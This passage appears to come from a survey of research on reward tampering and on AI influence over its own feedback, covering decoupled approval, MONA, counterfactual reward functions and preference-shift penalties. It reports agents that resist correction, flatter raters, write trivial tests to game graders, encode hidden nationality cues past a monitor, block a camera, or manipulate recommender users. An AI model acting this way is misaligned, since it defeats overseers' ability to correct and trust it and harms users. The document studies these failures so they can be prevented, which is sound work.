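The reward function consists of two $\Theta$ values, one for rocks and one for diamonds, each either +1 or −1. Each value has its own tile in the grid, and stepping on that tile flips the value. Another tile holds the user, who wants diamonds. If the agent steps there, the user sets diamonds to +1 and rocks to −1. The agent starts with the wrong values, +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. Its designers don't want it to avoid the user's tile or to step on the tiles that flip the values.

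The standard agent breaks these conditions. It makes sure both values are +1, for instance by avoiding the user and stepping once on the diamond tile, and then collects everything.

The TI-considering agent scores its plans with the incorrect reward function it starts with. Changing the diamond value would lead it to collect diamonds later, and each diamond loses a point under its current function. Meeting the user would be even worse, because the agent would then stop collecting rocks. It therefore gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the tiles.

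The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to gather rocks. It gains nothing by flipping a value or avoiding the user, because it scores the whole plan with its current reward function. It walks across the user's tile, receives the correct reward function, plans again and gathers diamonds.

The table compares the results, counting one object of each kind that the agent gathers.

| Agent | Final value of a rock and a diamond | What it gathers | Score by its own final function | Score by the user's function |
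|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +1, +1 | Rocks and diamonds | 2 | 0 |
| TI-considering | +1, −1 | Rocks | 1 | −1 |
| TI-ignoring | −1, +1 | Diamonds | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent does worse by the user's reward function than the agent that tampers, because it protects a reward function that is wrong. If it started with a correct function, the same agent would gather diamonds and avoid the tiles that could corrupt that function.

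The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because the user stands on its direct route and going around would take extra steps. The agent has no reason to seek or avoid correction, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would keep gathering rocks. If one of the value tiles lay on the shortest way to a rock, the agent would step on it. It also doesn't prepare for corrections it could have foreseen. Agents that try to learn what the user wants, or what the reward function would have become without their influence, can plan for such updates.

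### Three assumptions

The diagrams support these conclusions only if certain arrows are missing. Everitt and colleagues state the missing arrows as three assumptions.

| Assumption | Meaning | Which agent needs it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | The reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions | Both | Others can inspect the function, so the agent changes it to convince them that it will cooperate |
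| Uninformative | The reward function carries no information about how the world will change | TI-considering | The agent changes the function because the user's reaction would reveal something useful |
| State-based | The reward for a step depends on the state of the world, not on which function is in force at that step | Both | The function includes a penalty for any change to itself |

If all three assumptions hold, the only reason a TI-considering agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it. A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function at all, even if only the private and state-based assumptions hold. The remaining assumption is unnecessary here because the agent plans as if it will never observe its future reward functions, so it can't expect to learn anything from them.

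The first two failures in the table are examples from Everitt and colleagues. Everitt, Filan and colleagues considered the penalty as a shortcut in 2016 and found it unnecessary. It would also discourage harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes the agent compute faster. It would do more damage with a TI-ignoring agent, because a user's correction is also a change to the reward function. The agent would lose points by being corrected, so it would have a reason to walk around the user.

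Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that many real settings won't fully satisfy the assumptions. They suggest judging case by case how badly each assumption fails and what the consequences are. The privacy assumption seems especially likely to fail for an AI that deals with people or other AI systems, since what an agent is trying to achieve affects how others treat it.

### What the result leaves open

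Protecting the reward function doesn't protect the information it receives. The chess agent that refuses to rewrite its utility function might still rewrite the chessboard program so that it reports a win. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study this possibility with a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. Once a reinforcement learning agent is confident enough that the box exists, it uses the box to give itself the maximum reward of 1 at every step. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, a probability above two thirds that the box exists is enough. They point out that Schmidhuber's machine would not be safe either, because it could use the box without changing its own code.

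Everitt and colleagues build the same problem into a version of their grid where the agent sees only four nearby tiles and its reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its view of the goal area. The agent can add fake diamonds to its view, like small pictures taped to a camera lens. An agent that plans with its current reward function could still do this, because the function is unchanged and counts the fake diamonds too.

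Hibbard's remedy is to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. An agent that has taped a picture to its own lens can still believe the goal area is empty. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether the task is done. A TI-considering agent, unlike a TI-ignoring one, may also have a reason to preserve the model that produces its beliefs, since a new model might represent the same world differently and so change what the agent pursues.

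Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent maximizes the objective its designers set, and they leave aside whether a trained system would adopt it. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't set the objective they analyze, because it reinforces whatever led to the reward the system actually received. A developer could imitate planning with the current function by copying a coding model's tests before it starts and scoring its work with the copy, so that editing the originals wouldn't raise its score. But the diagrams can't show whether the trained model would plan by a fixed function of its own, or whether it would protect that function from later training. Everitt and colleagues name practical algorithms and experiments where tampering is possible as the next step.

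Finally, the argument concerns a reward function stored in a machine. If that function depends on what a person wants, an agent may still gain by changing the person. Demski and Garrabrant warn that even Dewey's agent could have a motive to drug people if drugging them made its job easier.

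## Can approval be collected so that an action cannot improve its own rating?

Approval-based designs let the rater's views change and try to ensure only that an action can't improve its own rating. The simplest way is to ask for the rating before the AI acts. Decoupled approval aims for a similar effect without making the AI wait for the rating. A later method, MONA, protects each rating less but stops the AI from gaining by setting up higher future ratings.

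### Asking before acting

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it "if he considered it at length" (for example, for a few hours), and then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh doesn't have to rate every action himself.

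Arthur considers only the rating of his next action. Any long-term planning has to come from Hugh, who gives an action a high rating if he expects it to turn out well. If Arthur plays chess, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, even if better ones exist. Christiano concludes that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by Arthur's ability or Hugh's, whichever is lower. He hopes to raise this limit by imagining a Hugh with more time, assistants, powerful computers or advice from Arthur himself. But very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities, so Christiano prefers to imagine hours of thought rather than centuries.

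The result also depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. To prevent this, Hugh could penalize a collapse far more than an unnecessary detour, or approve of the crossing only if Arthur knows the bridge is safe.

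In one version of the proposal, Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh enters after the fact. Christiano writes that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", because he only predicts them. But if Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate flattery after hearing it, the prediction includes the flattery's effect on him, and Arthur has a reason to flatter. He has no such reason if he predicts how Hugh would rate the idea of flattering him before hearing any flattery.

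Uesato and colleagues describe a direct way to obtain the earlier rating, which they call human-in-the-loop approval. The AI describes an action to a supervisor and acts only after the supervisor has rated it. The action may corrupt later ratings, but it has already received its own. Uesato and colleagues consider this method impractical because a supervisor has to answer before every step.

### Two draws from one policy

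Decoupled approval lets the supervisor answer later. At each step, training proceeds as follows:

1. The AI observes the current situation, $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy to carry out. It separately draws an action $k$ from the same policy to ask about.
3. It carries out $a$, which leads to a new situation, $s'$.
4. The supervisor rates $k$ as a choice in situation $s$. By this time, $a$ may have corrupted the rating.
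5. The algorithm adjusts the probability of $k$ according to the rating it receives. It makes no update for $a$ and gives no weight to ratings at later steps.

The algorithm can ignore later ratings because the supervisor is supposed to have already considered the long-term consequences of $k$. Uesato and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to judge them accurately.

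The executed and queried actions will sometimes be the same. An AI that flatters half the time will both flatter and ask about flattery in a quarter of its steps. But flattery is just as likely to be executed when the AI asks about something else. If flattery makes the supervisor more generous, it raises the ratings of all queried actions equally on average.

### Why an equal boost cancels out

Uesato and colleagues prove this for corruption that adds the same amount to every possible rating. Let $\delta(s,k)$ be the supervisor's true approval of the queried action, and let $c_{s'}$ be the amount added in the situation that the executed action produces. The algorithm receives $\delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$.

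A policy gradient algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters, $\theta$, by an amount proportional to the rating multiplied by $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, which is the direction that makes $k$ more likely. The average adjustment has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

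The first part is the adjustment the AI would get from honest ratings. The second part contains all the corruption. It splits into a product because $c_{s'}$ depends only on the executed action, which is independent of $k$. The last factor in that product is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

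The actions' probabilities must add up to 1, so an equal boost to every action can't make them all more likely. No matter how large the corruption is, it therefore doesn't change the average update.

In coupled approval, the usual arrangement, the supervisor rates the executed action, so $a$ and $k$ are the same and the split is no longer valid. An action that causes more corruption then receives a higher rating, and training reinforces it.

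Drawing the two actions independently is not always enough. Uesato and colleagues also adapted decoupled approval to Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, and tried it on a toy problem with two actions. The true approval was 1 for one action and 0 for the other, but taking the worse action also added 10 to every rating. Whenever the policy drifted toward the worse action, both draws were likely to select it. Over the whole run, queries about that action therefore tended to coincide with inflated ratings, even though the draws were independent at each step.

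The correction was to make larger updates for actions the AI rarely asks about. In 98 of 100 runs, the corrected algorithm favored the better action more than 80% of the time. Without the correction, this happened in 15% of runs, and with coupled approval it never happened.

### When flattery improves only its own rating

An example shows how far the proof covers persuasion. Suppose a supervisor's true approval is 1 for an honest reply and 0 for a flattering one, and the AI flatters with probability $p$.

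First, suppose hearing flattery raises all of the supervisor's ratings by 5. Under coupled approval, flattery receives 5 and honesty receives 1, so training reinforces flattery. Under decoupled approval, honesty receives $1 + 5p$ on average and flattery receives $5p$, so honesty stays ahead by 1, as the proof requires.

Now suppose hearing flattery raises only the supervisor's ratings of flattery, by 5. Honesty always receives 1. Flattery receives 5 if the AI has just flattered the supervisor and 0 otherwise, so its average rating is $5p$, where $p$ is the probability that the AI has just flattered. Flattery has the higher average when $p$ exceeds 0.2.

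| Probability of flattery | Average ratings if the boost applies to everything | Average ratings if the boost applies only to flattery |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Honesty 1.5, flattery 0.5 | Honesty 1, flattery 0.5 |
| 20% | Honesty 2, flattery 1 | Honesty 1, flattery 1 |
| 30% | Honesty 2.5, flattery 1.5 | Honesty 1, flattery 1.5 |

If the probability of flattery is above 20%, training makes flattery more common, which raises its average rating further. Below 20%, flattery tends to die out. The result therefore depends on how often the AI flattered when training began and on how persuasive it is, because the threshold is the honest advantage divided by the boost. If flattery raised its own rating by 50, training would reinforce it at any probability above 2%.

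Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and exclude them from their proof. They suspect the guarantee might still hold if the AI is unlikely enough to choose these actions. The flattery example fits that suggestion, but they leave a rigorous treatment to future work.

Successful persuasion often falls into the excluded category, because it changes what people think of particular things. Showing Bob a conspiracy theory raises his rating of being shown one from −100 to 100 and lowers his rating of doing nothing from 10 to −100. If he rates the queried action after the executed action has affected him, showing him a conspiracy theory gets an average rating of $-100 + 200p$ and doing nothing gets $10 - 110p$, where $p$ is now the probability of showing him a conspiracy theory. Showing him one therefore gets the higher average rating once $p$ exceeds about 0.35. If natural Bob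 rates the proposal before the AI acts, doing nothing gets the higher rating whatever the value of $p$.

Chatbots pose a further problem because a person normally has to read a queried reply to rate it, and reading it may be enough to persuade them. Flattery in the reply then raises its rating by the full amount even if the AI never sends it to a user. Asking for approval in advance doesn't help if the proposal is the reply itself. The supervisor could rate a neutral description of the reply instead, but would then know less about whether the reply was good.

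Even when the cancellation works, it applies to only one step at a time. The AI's earlier actions may already have changed the person giving approval. If months of flattery have taught a user to rate flattery at 5 and honesty at 1, regardless of what the AI has just done, the algorithm treats those ratings as true approval and reinforces flattery, however rare it is. A myopic AI has no incentive to teach users to prefer flattery in order to get better ratings later, but it may do so by accident.

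Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because they have to judge an action the AI may not have taken, which means imagining what would have happened next.

### Apples and movable ratings

Testing the method requires an environment in which an agent can interfere with its ratings. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform of simulated worlds in which feedback passes through physical objects. In the version used to test decoupled approval, the distance between two blocks represented a rating, so an agent could change the rating by pushing or throwing a block. Moving one block corrupted only the next rating, while moving the other corrupted all later ratings.

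Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a 3D task called Unlock Door. Small apples in a large room were worth 1 point each. A large apple worth 10 lay behind a door, which the agent could unlock by standing on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best plan was to gather the small ones first.

Uesato and colleagues simulated the approver. They first trained an agent whose rewards were secure from tampering, then used its estimates of each action's value as approval. This approver did not penalize tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the rating an agent observed ever differed from the true one by more than 10.

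| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Policy gradient with coupled approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient with decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Agent trained with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement appeared before decoupling. Agents with coupled approval were myopic, so they had no incentive to search for blocks. They gathered apples until they came across a block, threw it to raise their rating, then went back to the task. Decoupling removed the reward for throwing blocks. The remaining 6% tampering rate matches that of the agent with secure rewards, which had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. In the Q-learning versions, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

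The figures are averages over two training runs, or three for standard reinforcement learning, whose tampering rate varied by 20% between runs. The benefit of decoupling also depended on the task. In a second task, with an approver that had learned to avoid tampering, the coupled and decoupled policy gradient agents both tampered in 1% of episodes. But in 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, the decoupled agent always earned at least 80% of the approver's return, while the coupled agent did so in 35% of the problems.

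Uesato and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty for tampering that a learned detector recognized, but the agent eventually learned to tamper in ways the detector missed.

The blocks don't strictly satisfy the proof's assumption of an equal boost, so the experiment suggests that the method can work even when that assumption doesn't hold exactly. But moving a block doesn't make a person come to like what the AI has been doing. Each approval-based agent also trained for about 100 million steps, which took far more feedback than people could provide. The experiment is good evidence that decoupling can stop an agent from exploiting a corruptible rating channel, but weak evidence about persuasion.

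### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some forms of influence pay off only after several steps. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, address these with Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At step $i$, the AI chooses the action that maximizes

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with what comes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead add the rewards that the AI actually goes on to receive. Under MONA, the overseer should not base approval on how the action turned out.

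MONA is designed to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward through an undesired plan that needs at least two steps to work. For example, an AI might spend ten conversations making a user dependent on it to get better ratings in the eleventh. Under MONA, the later ratings don't reinforce the earlier conversations. Farquhar and colleagues confirm with a causal influence diagram that the current action has no path to its score through later states or rewards.

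Under MONA, the AI can still gain by influencing the approval of its current action, for instance by making the overseer think the action will turn out well. Unlike decoupled approval, MONA has the overseer rate the action the AI actually chose. It therefore doesn't solve flattery within a single reply, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. They also warn that this manipulation becomes more likely if the AI explains why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it. RLHF on single replies has the same weakness.

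### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, Google's language model, on two-step tasks. Both methods received the same rewards, but ordinary training also used the reward from the second step to reinforce the first.

In the first setting, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model graded whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran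 each method ten times. To leave room for improvement, they had told the model at the start to act as a bad programmer, which makes the setting less natural.

In the second setting, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. By design, nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

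The ordinarily trained model scored higher than that without triggering a monitor that looked for references to nationality. It had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more critically for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues switched only the nationality on each application, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and the switch made little difference.

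The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. It could earn more by first pushing a box in front of the camera. With a horizon of one and accurate approval, the agent delivered one box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task at all, but they could still find a horizon at which it did so without blocking the camera.

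They also report an inconclusive test in which language models bid against each other in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to produce collusion and MONA to prevent it, but no stable collusion developed under either method.

### Approval that depends on results

A developer could save the overseer's time by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using the result as approval. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications, and the hidden use of nationality came back. The model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen decision-maker, even though the decision-maker wasn't learning to cooperate.

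They therefore rank ways of producing approval by how much the approval depends on outcomes. At the safest end, overseers ask whether the action would help them complete the task themselves. A less restrictive overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI continues the task. At the other end, the overseer watches the whole task and rewards the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. An overseer who doesn't see results will miss some harms that are obvious in hindsight, but rewarding results gives the AI a reason to manipulate those results.

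Forecasting better does not necessarily make an overseer safer. If the overseer of the loan model consulted a prediction market, traders might notice the code hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would succeed.

### What MONA costs

An AI trained with MONA misses good strategies that its overseer can't recognize. In 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think an AI trained this way would be unlikely to learn such a move, because no overseer would have approved of it beforehand.

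An AI trained with MONA can still do better than its overseer. Suppose approval equals the reward an expert would go on to collect after the AI's action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an AI that perfectly maximizes MONA's objective will then earn at least as much as the expert, and will be optimal if the expert is. This is because the AI can choose the best available action at each step before the expert hypothetically takes over.

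Developers also have to decide how much counts as one step. A step should be small enough for the overseer to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable harm on its own. For a very capable AI, steps might have to be extremely short. Even then, MONA doesn't guarantee that the AI will avoid multi-step hacking. The first step of a harmful plan may look good for other reasons, and the AI may pursue goals it acquired in other parts of its training.

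Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because they thought that developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking and that the loss of performance wasn't yet worthwhile. The case for waiting is weaker now. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes agents that often cheat on automated tests and explicitly reason about fooling the grader. However, MONA would prevent only some of this cheating. A model can hard-code the expected answers to a set of tests in a single step, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't stop this in their programming task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA as a method against deception by AI agents, where the concern is plans that extend over many steps.

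MONA's usefulness depends on whether developers can build good enough overseers. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this in the camera grid. Data released from the original experiments show that a neural network agent blocked the camera in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training. Under MONA with a perfect approver, it never blocked the camera and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approver with simple models trained on examples to predict good and bad behavior. In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

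This doesn't show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most settings only once. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or start blocking the camera again.

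## Can an AI be scored by the person one would have been without it?

Under decoupled approval and MONA, the AI may already have changed the person who rates it. Scoring by the person's initial preferences avoids this, but also ignores every change they go through on their own. Counterfactual designs try to avoid both problems by using the judgment the person would have made at each moment without the AI's influence.

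The judgment a person would have made without the AI's influence never actually occurs, so someone has to estimate it. Before that, someone has to decide what the AI would have been doing instead.

### A reward function from another history

Everitt and colleagues apply the idea to an agent whose users can update its reward function. The designers choose a safe policy, a fixed rule for acting that should have little effect on those updates. The agent predicts which reward function it would have had at each step under the safe policy, and uses that prediction to score what it really does. If $\tilde{\Theta}_t$ is the predicted reward function for step *t*, the agent maximizes the expected value of

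$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \tilde{\Theta}_t)$$

The states $S_t$ are the ones its actual plan would produce. Only the reward functions are hypothetical.

In the world of rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that following this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It doesn't need to run into the user first, as the TI-ignoring agent did.

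As in the envelope example, the agent gains nothing by tampering with the real reward function. But it may be unsure what the hypothetical function is, and the real one may offer clues. Everitt and colleagues show that, under the three assumptions they made for planning with the current reward function, the agent's only possible reason to influence its real function is to make it more informative about the hypothetical one. This is often welcome, since the agent is trying to find out what people want, but it could also lead the agent to interrogate a user by force. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the one for TI-ignoring agents, which have no such motive.

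The agent can plan for corrections it expects, but it may ignore a real correction that users would not have made under the safe policy. People often correct an AI in response to something it has done. If the safe policy would never have caused the harm that users object to, the hypothetical users have nothing to correct. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about the learning process. Users could then replace that process with one that outputs the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to stop them.

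### Choosing which parent to ask

Armstrong and colleagues examine when an agent can steer what it learns about its own reward function. In their framework, a learning process assigns probabilities to different reward functions based on the agent's history of actions and observations. They define two properties such a process can have.

A process is *unriggable* if the agent expects to end up with the same reward function, on average, whatever policy it follows. A process is *uninfluenceable* if facts about the world settle how likely each reward function is to be right, so that the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. If $h$ is the history, $\mu$ a possible environment and $R$ a reward function, an uninfluenceable process satisfies

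$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

The agent's actions can change $P(\mu \mid h)$, its beliefs about which environment it is in, but not $P(R \mid \mu)$, which links each environment to a reward function.

Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The child adopts whatever answer that parent gives. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it yields a reward of 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine yields 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. Whether the child can steer the outcome depends on what the child believes about the parents:

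- If the parents are sure to agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child picks a career by picking a parent.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whoever the child asks. But the child can still influence it. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of parent decides the result, so no fact about that world settles the right career.

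An unriggable process can still give an agent an incentive to behave badly. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game, and the agent is meant to be rewarded when its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping the sides, so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But the agent does best by making the swap, because losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one.

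Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is a richer set of possible environments in which some uninfluenceable process gives the same expected reward function after every history, so the agent's best behavior is the same under both. This result applies to the chess agent too, so some uninfluenceable process would also lead an agent to lose on purpose. Making a process uninfluenceable stops the agent from steering it, but designers still have to make sure it produces the right reward function.

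Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by choosing a default policy and scoring the agent by what it would have learned by following that policy. Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1. The default policy walks to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. An agent that has asked neither parent gives each career half weight.

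| What the agent believes about the answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother to hear what it already knows, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Avoids both parents and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer is an independent coin flip | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
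| Both give the same answer, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The most worrying result is that the ordinary agent chooses not to ask. It can predict that either parent would say "doctor", but it calculates that it earns 4.9 as long as it never receives the answer.

The comparison favors the counterfactual agent by construction, because the default policy also defines the correct answer. If the default policy had led to the father, the counterfactual agent in the first row would have gone for the stethoscope. Whoever chooses the default policy can therefore choose which judgments are used to score the agent.

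### Cutting the path through the person

Farquhar and colleagues generalize the approach to anything an AI should not use as a means to its ends. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A user's political views are an example. Their method doesn't require designers to decide which views are better.

In a causal influence diagram, the AI's action can affect a person's views directly or indirectly, for instance by changing what the person's friends talk about. Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows into the person's views from both the action and the rest of the world, but keep the other paths from the action to the score. They call the result a path-specific objective because it counts only the effects that travel along approved paths.

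To compute the training signal, the designers first choose a default action or policy and estimate how the person's views would develop under it. They then simulate the action the AI is considering and let it affect everything except those views. The reward function scores this mixture of the AI's actual effects and the person's default views. In notation, the score of action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}$$

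where $\pi$ is the policy the AI expects to follow later, $\bar a$ is the default action and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate part of the world would develop under it.

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the default views. The most principled is to simulate a trusted policy. Designers who can't do this may use a rule for how such views usually change. The crudest is to assume that the views stay as they are now. Several earlier designs are special cases of this approach. Planning with the current reward function holds the delicate part fixed, while the counterfactual reward function simulates a different policy. Decoupled approval also simulates a policy, but it uses the AI's own policy with a separately drawn action.

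A toy example shows how the resulting agent behaves. A person is blocking the short path to an ice cream cone. The long path earns 1, because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path earns 10, but the agent would have to push the person into a river to use it. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent that scores its plans as if the person will stay on the path takes the long way, because pushing doesn't appear to open the short one. If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, this second agent takes the short path.

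Farquhar and colleagues describe this agent as having no intent to move the person, since it gains nothing from doing so. But when they gave it a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path.

Farquhar and colleagues found the same limit in a simulated recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever they saw. Training periodically replaced the worst-scoring recommenders with copies of the best, which favored recommenders that had made their users more predictable. The researchers then computed the scores from users' default tastes instead, and tried three ways of estimating those tastes. All three slowed the drift in users' real tastes, with little loss of accuracy. But none stopped it, and even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift.

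An accurate recommender shows people more of what they already like, and in this simulation, that alone changes them. In real life, the posts that interest someone most might also be the ones that radicalize them. A recommender would then radicalize people as a by-product of serving them well, even though it gained nothing from the change.

### Comparing a recommender with a random feed

A designer who wants to limit side effects as well can measure how much people have changed and penalize the AI for it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this with simulated users in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Their ideal baseline is how a person's preferences would develop if that person could see and process all available content without a recommender choosing for them. Since nobody can do that, the researchers substituted a recommender that picks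 items at random and called the resulting changes natural preference shifts.

They first trained a neural network on users' past choices to infer what each user wanted and predict how those preferences would change under a different recommender. They then trained new recommenders to maximize

$$\hat r(u_t^{\pi}) + \hat r(u_0, \pi) + \hat r(u_t^{\text{rnd}}, \pi)$$

Each term estimates how engaging the chosen item would be for a different version of the user. The first uses the preferences the user has developed with the recommender $\pi$, the second uses their initial preferences, and the third uses the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. A recommender that changes its users scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

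The simulated users were easier to predict, and so more engaging to serve, if they had certain tastes. This gave a recommender a reason to push them toward those tastes. Carroll and colleagues compared short-sighted recommenders with ones trained to plan ahead:

| Recommender | Judged by current preferences | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
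| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Plans ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by giving people what they would not otherwise have wanted. The penalty reversed this, but it also reduced that recommender's engagement by about 30%, which a company would be unlikely to regard as small. Part of the improvement is unsurprising, because the penalized recommenders were trained on the same three measures that the table reports. Since Carroll and colleagues designed the users so that manipulation would increase engagement, the experiment can't show how often it does so with real people.

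### Natural change as a judge or as a limit

In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues express the idea in the DR-MDP model. The *natural-shifts* objective scores each step by the cognitive states the person might have been in under the inaction policy, weighted by their probabilities:

$$U_{\text{NS}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(x_t)$$

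Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. The *constrained real-time* objective uses the person's actual preferences at each step, but allows only policies under which those preferences develop exactly as they would have without the AI:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(x_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

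The two objectives give different results if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI meets him. If the AI leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state after one step.

| Plan over three steps | Initial reward | Natural-shifts reward | Real-time reward, with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracies three times | 300 | 100 − 100 − 100 = −100 | Not allowed |
| Show them once, then do nothing | −100 | 100 + 10 + 10 = 120 | Not allowed |
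| Do nothing three times | −300 | −100 + 10 + 10 = −80 | −80 |

Scoring by natural shifts lets Bob recover, unlike scoring by his initial preferences, but he recovers one step late because the AI gives him what he wants for as long as he would have wanted it without the AI. The natural-shifts objective therefore still allows influence in the wide sense. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, it leads the AI to turn a man into the poet he dreams of being, although he will hate the life. The constraint rules out such effects, but in most of their examples the best policy it allows is to do nothing.

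Kanwal and Tran propose a looser limit, which they call *bounded influence*. It is one of several constraints they would place on an AI that tries to improve a person's well-being. They measure the distance $d$ between the person's expected preferences under the AI's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

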